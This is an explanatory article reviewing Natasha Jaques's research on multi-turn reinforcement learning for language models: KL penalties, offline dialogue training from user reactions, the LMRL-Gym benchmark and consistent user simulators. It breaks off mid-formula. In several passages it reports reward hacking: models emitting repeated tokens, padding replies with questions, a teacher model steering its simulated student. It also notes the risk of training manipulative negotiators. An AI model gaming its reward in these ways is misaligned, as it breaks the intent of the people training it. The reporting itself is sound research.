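# Natasha Jaques's research on multi-turn reinforcement learning for language models

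## Jaques's early experiments with rewards from conversation, 2016–2022

Natasha Jaques is a computer scientist who works on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward. She is an assistant professor at the University of Washington. According to *Natasha Jaques*, Schmidt Sciences' profile of her as a 2025 fellow, she is also a staff research scientist at Google DeepMind. She argues that developers should train language models on how a whole conversation turns out, not only on the quality of each reply.

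### Terms and the two objectives

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Reinforcement learning treats the model as a *policy*, which picks the next token or reply given the conversation so far, and trains it to maximize a number called the *reward*. A *turn* is one message by one party. Most readers probably know this method from chatbots trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people judge samples of a model's output, developers fit a second model (the reward model) to those judgements, and the policy learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

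Single-turn training scores each reply by itself. Write *s* for the conversation so far, *y* for the reply, *r* for the reward and π for the policy. The aim is then to maximise the expected reward of one reply, with conversations drawn from some collection *D*:

$$J_{\text{single}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\big[\,r(s,y)\,\big]$$

Multi-turn reinforcement learning maximises the expected sum of rewards over all *T* replies in a conversation:

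$$J_{\text{multi}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\,\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{\,t-1}\,r(s_t,y_t)\Big]$$

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0, only the first reply matters. The larger difference is that each new state *s* in the second formula contains the model's last reply and the person's response, so a reply can be valuable because of what it leads to. For example, a rater who sees only one message may prefer a finished itinerary to a question about someone's travel dates, even if the question would lead to a better trip.

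Learning is harder when a reward arrives late, because training has to work out which earlier action caused it, a problem researchers call credit assignment. One tool for this is the Q-function, which estimates the total future reward if the policy takes a given action now. It also matters whether training is online, with the model holding new conversations as it learns, or offline, with the model learning from a fixed set of recorded ones.

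### Sequence Tutor and the KL penalty

Jaques's first contribution had nothing to do with conversation. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, wanted to improve a network that generates sequences without wiping out what it had learned from data. They first trained a recurrent network to predict the next item in real examples and froze a copy of it. A second network, starting from the same weights, then learned by reinforcement to maximise

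$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[r(\tau)]/c \;-\; D_{KL}\big[q(\tau)\,\|\,p(\tau)\big]$$

where τ is a whole sequence, *q* the new policy's distribution over sequences and *p* that of the frozen copy. The second term is the KL penalty, a cost for drifting away from the output probabilities of the original pre-trained model. The constant *c* sets the balance: the larger it is, the less the reward weighs. At the level of a single token the penalty splits into two parts. One adds log *p*, which favours tokens the original model found likely. The other subtracts log π, which keeps the policy from settling on a few favourite outputs.

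The team tried this on melodies, with rewards for following rules of composition such as staying in key and resolving large leaps. The pre-trained network had learned from 30,000 songs, but 63.3% of its notes fell in excessively repeated runs. All three versions of Sequence Tutor reduced that to 0.03% or less, and listeners in an online study rated their melodies significantly more pleasing. A network trained on the rules alone, without the penalty, chose notes that were close to random by the standards of the original model.

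In her second TalkRL podcast interview, published on 14 March 2023 (Goodpods, *Natasha Jaques 2*, 2023), Jaques explained the idea using the other application, drug-like molecules written as strings of characters. A model that only imitates known molecules does not produce especially good ones, but one that only maximises a score for ease of synthesis produces long chains of carbon, which score well and are useless as drugs. This is *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. The KL penalty restricts the search to strings that resemble real molecules.

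The penalty limited the damage from an incomplete reward but did not prevent all of it. Jaques and colleagues found that their model could exploit the reward by producing a lone "N" over and over or a string of carbons, so they added hand-written penalties against both. With those in place, the share of valid molecules rose from 30.3% to 35.8%, and the molecules became easier to synthesise. But a separate measure of drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417 because the tuned model favoured simple, carbon-heavy structures.

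Later RLHF systems also pre-trained on text, optimised for human feedback, and subtracted a KL penalty for moving too far from the pre-trained model. Schmidt Sciences credits Jaques with "foundational techniques" for RLHF, which is fair for the KL penalty, though the idea is older. *Sequence Tutor* traces KL control to work by Emanuel Todorov in 2007 and by Hilbert Kappen, Konrad Rawlik and their colleagues in 2012, and one of its algorithms generalises Rawlik's. Jaques and her co-authors claimed novelty for applying these methods to deep networks and using them to stay close to a model pre-trained on data. Jaques told TalkRL that the reward model in RLHF went back to OpenAI's early work on learning from human preferences.

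### Learning from what people type

As a doctoral student at MIT, Jaques then applied the penalty to chatbots. For *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) put more than 40 dialogue models on a website, let people chat with them about anything, and collected 14,232 pairs of user message and model reply. They trained offline because a chatbot that learns live from strangers can pick up abusive language, and they wanted to test each new policy before releasing it to the public.

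The reward came mostly from the user's own words. Asking people to press a button after every reply is a nuisance, the team reasoned, while their messages already carry a reaction. So the researchers scored several things:

- the sentiment of the user's message, using a network trained to predict the emojis in tweets, and shifts from negative to positive sentiment;
- laughter, by counting each "ha";
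- the length of the conversation and the number of words the user typed;
- the similarity in meaning between the user's message and the reply.

They added a reward for replies containing questions, since asking questions is part of good listening. The model could earn this reward no matter how the user responded.

Each action in the training was one token out of a vocabulary of 20,000. Q-learning updates the estimate for a token by adding the immediate reward to the discounted value of the best next token:

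$$Q(s,a)\;\leftarrow\; r+\gamma\,\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

At the last token of a reply, the researchers appended the human's answer to the conversation and took the next value from the first token of the model's following turn. This step carries reward from one turn back to an earlier one.

In offline training, the maximum in this formula leads to overestimates, because estimates for tokens that rarely occur in the recordings are noisy and the maximum picks whichever happen to be too high. An online learner would try those tokens, get a poor result and correct its estimates, but an offline learner can't test them. To counter this, the team ran the value network several times with random parts switched off and kept the lowest estimate. They also added the KL penalty from *Sequence Tutor*. A further variant, Ψ-learning, replaces the hard maximum with a smooth average over next tokens.

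Without the penalty, training led to reward hacking. The model trained with ordinary Q-learning included a question in every turn and always ran to the 30-token limit, with phrases such as "where did you say to me?". With the penalty, the model's replies stayed in recognisable English and became more cheerful and supportive.

Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) collected more data for a second study, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*. They gathered 46,061 pairs and kept 45,179 after removing profanity, one-character replies and invalid input. The dialogue model had 76.6 million parameters, which was small even for 2020. In both studies, paid online workers chatted with the finished bots and rated them from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy, for a total between 5 and 35. In the first study, 90 workers gave 718 ratings, after at least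 three turns with each bot. In the second, 80 workers gave 600 ratings, after at least six turns.

| Model | Total rating, 2019 study | Total rating, 2020 study | Positive reactions from users, 2020 (z-score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained model, no reinforcement learning | 18.59 | 16.03 | −0.04 |
| Q-learning with KL penalty | 13.98 | 12.18 | 0.10 |
| Ψ-learning with KL penalty | 14.67 | 11.30 | 0.25 |
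| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 10.58 | 10.17 | −0.20 |
| Ordinary Q-learning | 11.91 | 8.70 | 0.01 |

Batch-constrained Q-learning was the leading alternative to the KL penalty at the time. It draws candidate tokens from the pre-trained model and picks the one with the highest estimated value, but does not include the pre-trained model's probabilities in the value estimates. The KL penalty outperformed this method and ordinary Q-learning by a statistically significant margin in both studies. The finding holds up well as a comparison of offline algorithms.

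People preferred the model in the top row, which had received no reinforcement learning. In 2019 Jaques and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that quality ratings had not improved over this pre-trained model. Its rating of 18.59 comes from the appendix to the 2020 paper, which repeats the earlier ratings and adds this row. In the 2020 study, the Ψ-learning model drew the most laughter and positive sentiment from users, as it was trained to do, but its total rating fell by nearly five points.

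### Typed reactions against thumbs up and down

The website also had buttons for voting on individual replies, so the 2019 study could compare votes with sentiment as training signals. A model trained only on user sentiment scored 15.40 in total, against 13.00 for one trained only on votes. Jaques and her co-authors concluded that implicit signals such as sentiment are a more scalable way to learn what people like, because users voted too rarely for a model to learn from the votes.

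The larger data set supports this less clearly. In it, Jaques and colleagues measured 14.53 for votes and 14.40 for sentiment, each with a margin of error of about two points. Sentiment scored slightly higher on the single question about quality (2.60 against 2.53), but neither difference is meaningful. The best single reward, at 15.48, was for avoiding repetition, which requires no user feedback. The case for typed reactions therefore rests more on the fact that they are plentiful and take no extra effort to collect than on better results per message.

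Neither study was much of a test of training on whole conversations, although both used an objective that summed reward over many turns. The 2020 models had a discount factor of 0.5 per token, so a reward ten tokens ahead counted for about a thousandth of its value. The models also discarded any context more than five utterances old. The training mostly optimised the person's next reaction. Rewarding long conversations could have extended the training beyond that reaction, but Jaques and colleagues left length out of the final mix of rewards. They had compared 30 candidate rewards with the votes before choosing which to use, and found that replies in longer conversations were no more likely to get a thumbs up. They ended by calling for long-term rewards computed over many turns.

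### What went wrong, in Jaques's account

Jaques later said on the TalkRL podcast that the policy had probably overfitted quickly to a small data set and the rewards in it. Staying near the pre-trained model did not prevent this, because the policy could settle on a narrow set of replies that were both probable under that model and well rewarded. The agent became repetitive and "overly positive, polite and cheerful", and she joked that it was the most Canadian dialogue agent possible. The ratings in the 2020 study fit her description, since the widest gap between the pre-trained model and the tuned ones was in diversity.

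She also recalled that the team spread a reward for one sentence over its tokens, but discounted the reward for conversation length because nobody knows at the start how long a chat will last. Early replies therefore received only a small part of the credit for a long conversation. She said these discounted rewards across the whole conversation were "very difficult to optimize".

Jaques's own models learned from the reactions and votes that particular recorded replies had received, and she had no model that could judge new replies. OpenAI's researchers, meanwhile, collected comparisons between pairs of outputs and trained a reward model to predict which one people would prefer. Jaques praised this approach, which she thought scaled well because developers can query the reward model as often as they like. This suits proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the online method OpenAI used, which adjusts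 the policy in small steps towards higher reward and needs fresh samples as the policy changes. The comparisons are expensive to collect, but she pointed out that OpenAI's 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF had outperformed a supervised model of 175 billion parameters, so the human data might well be worth the expense.

Jaques recalled that reward models were somewhere between 70 and 80 percent accurate on held-out comparisons, and she thought a policy trained too long against one might collapse much as hers had. She still favored signals that people give without being asked. Sentiment is a poor guide when a user wants a frightening story, but a user who keeps rephrasing a prompt or edits the model's text has shown some dissatisfaction.

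By then Jaques had begun working with Sergey Levine, a collaboration behind much of her later work on dialogue. According to the biography on her website, she was at Google Brain from 2020 to 2022 and jointly held a visiting postdoctoral post in Levine's group at the University of California, Berkeley. In 2022 she and Levine wrote *Basis for Intentions* with Marwa Abdulhai, its first author, on inferring a person's goals from behaviour. Jaques reports in *Social Learning*, a list of papers on her website, that the method could recover an expert's reward function from only 100 samples.

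## The case for training on whole conversations and the LMRL-Gym benchmark, 2023–2025

### Why single-turn training discourages questions

A good question usually helps later, when the model can use the answer to do better. Training on one reply at a time doesn't count that later benefit, so it rewards asking only if the scorer happens to rate questions highly.

A made-up example shows the size of the effect. Suppose a person is thinking of one of eight equally likely cities. The model can guess, which ends the game, or ask a yes-or-no question that rules out half of the remaining cities. A correct guess earns 1, everything else earns 0, and each turn of delay multiplies the reward by a discount factor of 0.95. Asking *k* questions and then guessing is worth

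$$V(k)=0.95^{k}\cdot\frac{2^{k}}{8},\qquad k=0,1,2,3$$

Guessing at once is worth 0.125. Asking one question first raises that to about 0.24, two raise it to 0.45, and three raise it to 0.95³ ≈ 0.857, because only one city then remains. Single-turn training compares only the immediate rewards, 0.125 for a guess and 0 for a question, so the model learns to guess. Each question doubles the chance of a correct guess, so asking is worthwhile at any discount factor above 0.5. By this arithmetic, even a short question would have lowered the expected discounted reward for Jaques's 2020 chatbots, which used a discount factor of 0.5 per token.

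Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2023) made the general case for training on whole conversations in *LMRL Gym*. They wrote that even the best language models "rarely ask clarifying questions" or act now in ways that lead to better decisions several turns later. They observed that most research on reinforcement learning for these models optimised a single response for a quality score, typically derived from human preferences. They found this unsurprising, since testing multi-turn training requires someone for the model to talk to, and studies with human participants are slow and expensive.

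In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, an invited talk at NeurIPS 2025, Jaques said that reinforcement learning had brought massive gains but was "largely still limited to optimizing a single response to a user query", and that models were not learning to plan the course of a conversation.

One gap in the argument is that people who rate single replies can look ahead. A rater may score a clarifying question highly because they can imagine how the answer would help, and single-turn training would then teach the model to ask such questions. How much this helps depends on how well raters can predict the rest of a conversation, which is presumably harder for longer conversations.

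### The benchmark and its authors

LMRL-Gym is a set of eight tasks for comparing multi-turn training methods. It comes from Sergey Levine's lab. Seven of the paper's eight authors, including Levine, were at Berkeley, and the other, Kelvin Xu, was at Google DeepMind. Jaques is not an author, but the paper cites her 2020 dialogue study among earlier work on offline training, and its first author, Marwa Abdulhai, had already worked with her. The team posted the paper in November 2023 and published it at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2025.

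Each task has a set of recorded games for offline training and a simulator that plays the other side, for testing and online training.

| Task | What the model does | What it mainly tests | Recorded games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Moves towards a goal | Credit assignment, combining parts of different games | 1,240 |
| Text-Nav | Moves through rooms described in prose | The same, with more varied text | 2,500 |
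| Wordle | Guesses a hidden word from feedback | Gathering information | 1 million |
| Chess | Plays full games | Planning over 40 or more moves | 625,000 |
| Endgames | Finishes chess games with few pieces left | Strategy without memorised openings | 97,756 |
| 20 Questions | Identifies an object with yes-or-no questions | Gathering information | 100,000 |
| Guess My City | Identifies someone's home city with any questions | The same, with open-ended language | 100,000 |
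| Car Dealer | Sells a car to a buyer | Negotiation, credit assignment | 19,000 |

Maze and Text-Nav also have versions that hide the player's location. In the text games, the researchers mixed near-optimal play with deliberately worse play. A method then has to combine good moves from different games, including some that were lost. Researchers call this trajectory stitching.

For the two guessing games, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 generated both sides of 1,000 conversations. The team then fine-tuned two copies of GPT-2 medium, a much smaller model from 2019, one to ask questions and one to answer them. Conversations between the two produced the 100,000 training examples, and the answering model also serves as the simulator. The reward is −1 for each incorrect guess and 0 for the correct answer, according to the *LMRL Gym* code repository, so a faster solution scores higher.

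The team built Car Dealer in a similar way, with three types of seller and three types of buyer. A seller who likes giving discounts, for example, does best with a buyer who likes receiving them. The dealer aims to sell at a high price. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledged that this kind of training could also produce models that manipulate people, and that a simulator's replies might differ drastically from a person's. They meant the benchmark to compare algorithms and did not claim that it measured how well a model talks to people.

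### How the training methods compared

The simplest method was imitation, meaning supervised training on the recorded games. Filtered imitation used only the most successful games. Two offline methods, Monte Carlo returns and implicit language Q-learning (ILQL), learned a Q-function.

Monte Carlo returns fit the Q-function to what actually happened after each action in the recordings. Verma, Tec and colleagues (2026), in *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning*, write its training loss as

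$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MC}}=\mathbb{E}\big[(Q(s_t,a_t)-G_t)^2\big],\qquad G_t=\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{\,k-t}r_k$$

ILQL, which Charlie Snell, Levine and others introduced in 2022, also learns a value *V* for each state:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ILQL}}=\mathbb{E}\big[(r+\gamma V(s')-Q(s,a))^2\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[L_2^{\tau}(Q(s,a)-V(s))\big]$$

The last term is a lopsided squared error. With τ above 0.5, it penalises *V* more for falling below a recorded action's value than for exceeding it, which pushes *V* towards the value of the better recorded actions. This lets ILQL avoid taking the maximum over untested tokens, which caused overestimates in Jaques's offline experiments. Both methods then raise the imitation model's probabilities for tokens with high estimated value.

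The city game shows how Monte Carlo returns and ILQL differ. If the recorded players who asked one good question always guessed immediately afterwards, Monte Carlo returns would value that question at about 0.24, the return those players got. ILQL could connect the question to better follow-up play in other recordings and value it at up to 0.857.

The team also tested PPO, which trained on new games against the simulator and was limited to fewer than 100,000 samples. All trained models were versions of GPT-2. GPT-4 received no training on the tasks, only a prompt with instructions and several example games. In these scores from the 2023 paper, 0 is the lowest possible return, 50 is the average in the recorded games, and 100 is the maximum.

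| Task | Imitation | Filtered imitation | Monte Carlo | ILQL | PPO | Prompted GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, location visible | 58.2 | 68.9 | 75.0 | 99.9 | 79.7 | 78.2 |
| Wordle | 79.9 | 79.1 | 94.9 | 97.7 | 84.2 | 15.4 |
| Endgames | 35.1 | 17.7 | 50.2 | 45.8 | 77.5 | 0 |
| 20 Questions | 57.1 | 77.1 | 87.1 | 82.9 | 72.9 | 95.7 |
| Guess My City | 30.0 | 48.0 | 88.0 | 75.0 | 49.9 | 92.3 |
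| Car Dealer | 44.5 | 54.8 | 57.2 | 46.3 | 50.5 | 53.5 |

On every task, at least one reinforcement learning method beat plain imitation. The gain was large in Guess My City but tiny in full chess, where PPO scored 48.0 and imitation 47.2. In Car Dealer, the task closest to a real conversation with something at stake, Monte Carlo returns beat filtered imitation by only 2.4 points, while ILQL and PPO did worse than filtered imitation. PPO was also unstable in training.

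The simpler Monte Carlo returns beat ILQL on all three dialogue tasks, although ILQL should in principle be the stronger offline method. Abdulhai and colleagues suggested that ILQL's style of learning is harder to scale to complex text. ILQL trains its estimates partly on its other estimates, so errors can spread, while Monte Carlo returns use actual outcomes. Stitching probably also helps less in dialogue, because two conversations rarely pass through the same text as two maze games do through the same square.

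The ranking depends on the data, though. Verma and colleagues trained GPT-2 on the same 20 Questions and Car Dealer tasks but tested it on unfamiliar kinds of object and makes of car. With little data, Monte Carlo returns clearly beat ILQL at 20 Questions (1.01 against 0.38, scored by the number of questions left over). With ten times as much data, ILQL was slightly ahead (2.60 against 2.22). Its lead grew to 5.83 against 3.48 when the team added synthetic conversations and learned how much weight to give each one.

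GPT-4's lead in the two guessing games complicates the case against single-turn training. These tasks reward good questions most directly, and GPT-4 had no multi-turn training on them. Abdulhai and colleagues attribute the lead to the simulators being derived from GPT-3.5 conversations, which may have made their answers familiar to GPT-4. GPT-4 was also vastly larger than GPT-2. Even so, its scores show that a model can ask useful questions when a prompt says it is playing a guessing game. The complaint about clarifying questions is about whether a model asks them without being told to, which LMRL-Gym does not test.

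The team trained models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, which kept the benchmark affordable for small labs. Experiments with these models allow a fair comparison of algorithms that start from the same model and use the same simulator. They don't show whether a much larger model, which can already play these games, would gain as much from multi-turn training.

### Newer models on the guessing games

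Later studies of larger models mostly use variants of these tasks. In *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?*, Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira (2026) ran a version of Guess My City with 40 cities, yes-or-no questions and a limit of 30 turns. When the models saw only the conversation so far, Qwen3-8B found the city in 8% of games, or 94% if it could write out its reasoning before each question. It needed nearly 16 turns on average, although halving the remaining cities with each question would take about six. Extra training on language games made far less difference in this test. Llama-3.1-8B won 81% of games without it and 78% with it.

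Multi-turn training has helped larger models elsewhere. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025), with Levine as senior author, used a harder version of 20 Questions with 1,823 possible objects. GPT-5 with a prompt won 30.2% of games. QwQ-32B, a much weaker model, won 24.0% after ordinary multi-turn training with PPO and 32.1% after training with the paper's own method, which replaces a numerical Q-function with written critiques. On simulated retail customer service, which mixes conversation with tool use, GPT-5 scored 0.44, while QwQ-32B scored 0.52 with PPO and 0.56 with the new method.

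The original complaint also persisted into 2026 in a more precise form. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, 2026) gave GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and several open models problems with facts missing. The models almost always noticed the gap. But when a logic problem lacked two facts, they underestimated the number missing more than four times as often as they overestimated it, and they often stopped asking too early. They solved the logic problems correctly when the researchers supplied the missing facts, so the weakness was in asking. This is what we would expect if the argument against single-turn training is right, but the study did not compare training methods, so the weakness could have another cause.

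Asking more questions does not always lead to better results. On the games in *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.5 both solved about 74%, but Gemini took 6.8 turns on average and Claude took 12.9. GPT-5.4 took 7.9 turns on average and solved 49%.

### Judging whole conversations

In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) trained on comparisons between two complete conversations, so raters didn't have to guess where a reply would lead. No single score can represent preferences that are circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The method therefore looks for a policy that no other policy would beat more than half the time, and the team proved that it converges to one in small, fully enumerated problems.

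Shani and colleagues tested their methods by prompting Google's Gemini to play a teacher and a student, then judging the lessons against written principles of effective learning. The multi-turn methods significantly outperformed single-turn ones. Training directly on preference comparisons also beat multi-turn RLHF, which first uses them to train a reward model. No human students took part, so the result is better evidence for the training objective than for any claim about teaching.

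### Recorded histories

Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, identified a separate problem that would remain even if every reply received a perfect score. Developers often adapt single-turn training to dialogue by training the model only on the last reply of a recorded conversation, with everything before it as context. The model learns to continue conversations that another model conducted, but in use it has to continue its own, including its earlier mistakes and omissions.

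Their method, REFUEL, has the current policy hold the conversation up to a randomly chosen turn. The policy writes two different replies, *y* and *y′*, and plays out both conversations to the end. The difference between the two final rewards, *R* − *R′*, is an unbiased estimate of the difference between the replies' Q-values. Training then adjusts the new policy π, starting from the current policy π<sub>t</sub>, so that

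$$\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid s)}{\pi_t(y\mid s)}-\ln\frac{\pi(y'\mid s)}{\pi_t(y'\mid s)}\right)\approx R-R'$$

Training therefore raises a reply's probability relative to its rival's in proportion to how much better its conversation ended, and η sets the size of the change. REFUEL needs no separate Q-function. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with REFUEL outperformed the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on long dialogues. However, the 70-billion-parameter model also simulated the user, and GPT-4 was the judge, so the experiment doesn't show that people would prefer the smaller model.

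### Single-turn tools with a multi-turn reward

Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, showed that multi-turn training does not require a multi-turn algorithm. They let the current policy π hold a batch of conversations and fit a Q-function to the outcomes by the Monte Carlo method. They then run ordinary single-turn training with that Q-function as the reward model, collect new conversations and repeat. Their theorem concerns a new policy π′ that satisfies, in every state *s*,

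$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'}\big[Q^{\pi}(s,a)\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q^{\pi}(s,a)\big]$$

Such a policy does at least as well as the old one over whole conversations, because switching to π′ for one turn can't lower the expected total reward, and neither can switching at each later turn.

In the city game, the Q-function of a policy that always guesses assigns 0.125 to a guess among eight cities and 0.95 × 0.25 ≈ 0.24 to a halving question, because the policy would guess among four cities next. The question also has the higher value with four or two cities left, so one round of single-turn training on these values is enough to teach the best strategy. But a policy that always guesses never asks questions, so the value of a question can't be learned from its recorded conversations. Jiang and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest collecting more varied conversations.

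They tested the method on six negotiation games, with Qwen2.5-7B playing both sides. The most informative comparison is with a baseline that uses the same optimiser, GRPO, but treats each turn as an independent problem. GRPO is a relative of PPO that scores several sampled replies against one another.

| Game | GRPO, each turn by itself | GRPO with multi-turn Q-function |
|---|---|---|
| Craigslist | 0.54 | 0.55 |
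| Ultimatum | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Deal or No Deal | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| CaSiNo | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Job Interview | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Alliance | 0.55 | 0.65 |

The Q-function helped in five of the six games, but with three runs each, the margin is convincing only in Deal or No Deal and Alliance. In several games, the trained negotiator also asked about its partner's priorities and then proposed a complete deal sooner, although it was not rewarded for asking.

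The case for multi-turn training is thus about the objective. A single-turn optimiser can plan a conversation if the score for each reply includes its likely consequences, as a far-sighted human rater's score does. In practice the optimiser still matters a great deal, since PPO with the multi-turn objective scored below turn-by-turn GRPO in all six games.

### Conversations and tool use

Jaques's 2025 description of the field fits conversation with people much better than software agents. Jiang and colleagues agree that most widely used RLHF tools target single turns, but they cite multi-turn versions of PPO and GRPO for training coding and web agents. *GEM*, a 2026 toolkit, provides 24 environments for this kind of training and compares algorithms on them. A coding agent can easily run a program, read the error and try again thousands of times because the computer supplies each response.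 By the time of Jaques's talk, training over many steps was an established approach for such agents.

Conversation is harder because the next message has to come from a person or from something that imitates one. Salesforce's *UserRL* (2025) had already taken the second approach, training models over many turns with simulated users. It found that training was easier with GPT-4o as the simulated user, but that the open model Qwen3-32B was a workable and cheaper substitute. Such training depends on how closely the simulator behaves like a person and on whether the reward favours honest ways of reaching the goal. Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine worked on both problems in their joint work from 2025.

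## Simulated users and deceptive dialogue in the joint work with Levine's lab, 2025–2026

User simulators, the language models that play the human in multi-turn training, tend to drift out of character. One playing a depressed patient may turn cheerful after a single reply, and one playing a high-school student may start to reason like a postgraduate. RLHF makes this worse by pushing models towards an upbeat, helpful manner that doesn't suit a depressed or disagreeable person.

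Drift can also spoil the other model's training. In an earlier experiment on a curiosity reward by Jaques and others, a teacher model could easily talk its simulated student into a learning style that was easier to teach, which led to reward hacking.

In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (NeurIPS 2025), Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues reversed the usual set-up. They trained the simulated user to stay in character and kept the task agent (a therapist, a teacher or a chat partner) fixed. Levine and Jaques are the last two of the paper's six authors.

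### Three measures of consistency

Each measure relies on an LLM judge *J*, which returns 1 if two pieces of text are consistent and 0 if they are not. Call the persona *P* and the simulated user's lines *r*<sub>1</sub> to *r*<sub>T</sub>. Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of lines that fit the persona:

$$C_{\text{prompt}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}J(P,r_t)$$

Line-to-line consistency compares each line with all the earlier ones, and a single conflict costs the line its point:

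$$C_{\text{line}}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\min_{i<t}J(r_i,r_t)$$

For question-and-answer consistency, the judge writes *K* multiple-choice questions about the persona (five in the experiments). The simulator answers them after every line, and the score is the share of its answers â that match the correct answers *a*:

$$C_{\text{Q\&A}}=\frac{1}{TK}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K}J(a_k,\hat a_{t,k})$$

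Suppose the persona is a widower who sleeps badly and avoids his friends, and the simulator produces these four lines:

| Patient's line | Fits the persona | Fits his earlier lines |
|---|---|---|
| "I was awake until four every night this week." | 1 | – |
| "My friends rang and I didn't pick up." | 1 | 1 |
| "I've slept soundly all week." | 0 | 0 |
| "My wife and I are going dancing tonight." | 0 | 1 |

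Prompt-to-line consistency is 2/4 = 0.5. Line-to-line consistency is 2/3 ≈ 0.67, because no earlier line mentioned that his wife had died. Another score comes from asking the simulator whether he sleeps well and whether his wife is alive. If its answers follow its lines, it gets the first question right twice and the second three times, for a score of 5/8 ≈ 0.63.

Line-to-line consistency does not detect when a simulator abandons its persona at the start. In one of the paper's sample chats, a simulator assigned the persona of a sustainability coordinator from Wisconsin introduces itself as a wilderness rescuer from the Pacific Northwest and sticks to that story. As conversations grew longer, untrained Llama and Mistral models scored lower on prompt-to-line consistency but higher on line-to-line consistency. Abdulhai and colleagues suspected that the out-of-character lines agreed with one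 another, and chose prompt-to-line consistency as the training reward.

### Training the simulated user

The team generated about 39,000 lines of dialogue with Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, in conversations of 10 to 60 lines. The simulated patients covered 100 conditions that GPT-4o-mini wrote from clinical sources, the students covered 27 learning styles, and the chat partners had detailed life stories. The team first trained the Llama model to imitate these conversations, then trained it with PPO. Each action was a whole line, the state was the conversation so far, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge gave a reward between 0 and 1 after every line.

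The baselines were the untrained model, imitation alone, and KTO, an offline method that learns from examples labelled good or bad. The team tested each on 40 new conversations with existing personas. These are the prompt-to-line scores:

| Simulated role | Untrained | Imitation | KTO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | 0.619 | 0.980 | 0.968 | 0.981 |
| Student | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.585 | 0.994 |
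| Patient | 0.657 | 0.561 | 0.339 | 0.904 |

The abstract reports a cut in inconsistency of over 55%. That figure seems to come from the chat partner's score, which rose by 58.5% of its starting value. Inconsistent lines fell by more than that, by 95% for the chat partner, 97% for the student and 72% for the patient.

Reinforcement learning mattered most for the simulated patient. Imitation worked just as well for the chat partner, and much larger untrained models already scored at least 0.95 as students and 0.97 as chat partners. But as patients, Llama-3.1-70B scored only 0.639 and Qwen3-32B only 0.459. The trained patient also scored higher in long conversations, with 0.877 at 60 lines compared with 0.571 for the untrained one.

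It is less clear that the gains came from optimising whole conversations. The judge scores each line separately against the persona, so a line's reward doesn't depend on what follows. One inconsistent line may still lead to others, which would give the multi-turn objective some advantage. The paper doesn't include a comparison with single-turn PPO, which would have settled this.

### Consistency and realism

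Thirty people also rated lines for consistency. According to the paper's tables, the judge agreed with them 80.0% of the time, while they agreed with one another 72.9% of the time. The paper's text gives 76.7% and 69.2%. Either way, the judge is about as good as a typical rater, although the raters often disagreed with one another.

The judge also makes odd mistakes. In one sample conversation, a technician with impostor syndrome says he feels one wrong move will bring everything crashing down. The judge marked this as out of character because his persona attributes success to luck. Training on such verdicts favours patients who recite their listed symptoms. The final test can't detect this, since it uses the same measure and the same kind of judge as the reward. Abdulhai and colleagues write that human ratings supported the improvement, but their results include no human scores from before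 and after training. When GPT-4o-mini rated the trained simulators for coherence and adaptivity, the patients scored 50% and 40%, compared with 96% and 72% for the chat partners.

A perfectly consistent patient would also be unrealistic, because people change their minds. A patient whose mood improves during good therapy would lose points, and the team acknowledged that the measure may penalise such justified changes.

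The main reason to improve simulators is to train better assistants, but the paper doesn't test whether improved simulators do that. The therapist, teacher and chat partner stay fixed throughout.

### Less cooperative users

Chopra, Ghate and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing it in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, a paper from Jaques's lab without Levine. They started from almost the opposite criticism, that standard simulators are too cooperative, forthcoming and consistent. On a retail customer-service benchmark, real users wrote 9.2 words per message, compared with 54.6 for the standard simulator.

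The team did not retrain the simulator. They added instructions to its prompt that changed how the user communicates but kept the task the same. A computer program writes these instructions for a whole group of personas, and a language model repeatedly edits the program, keeping versions that score well. The score for a program *G* has two parts:

$$M(G)=\lambda_h\,\bar P(\text{human})+\lambda_b\,\bar B_{\text{cover}},\qquad \lambda_h+\lambda_b=1$$

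The first part comes from a classifier that tells real users from the standard simulator by 19 features of their messages, such as length, politeness and pushback. The second is higher when the personas cover the range of real behaviour. It depends on the distances between the set *F* of simulated conversations and the set *H* of human ones, each described by the same features:

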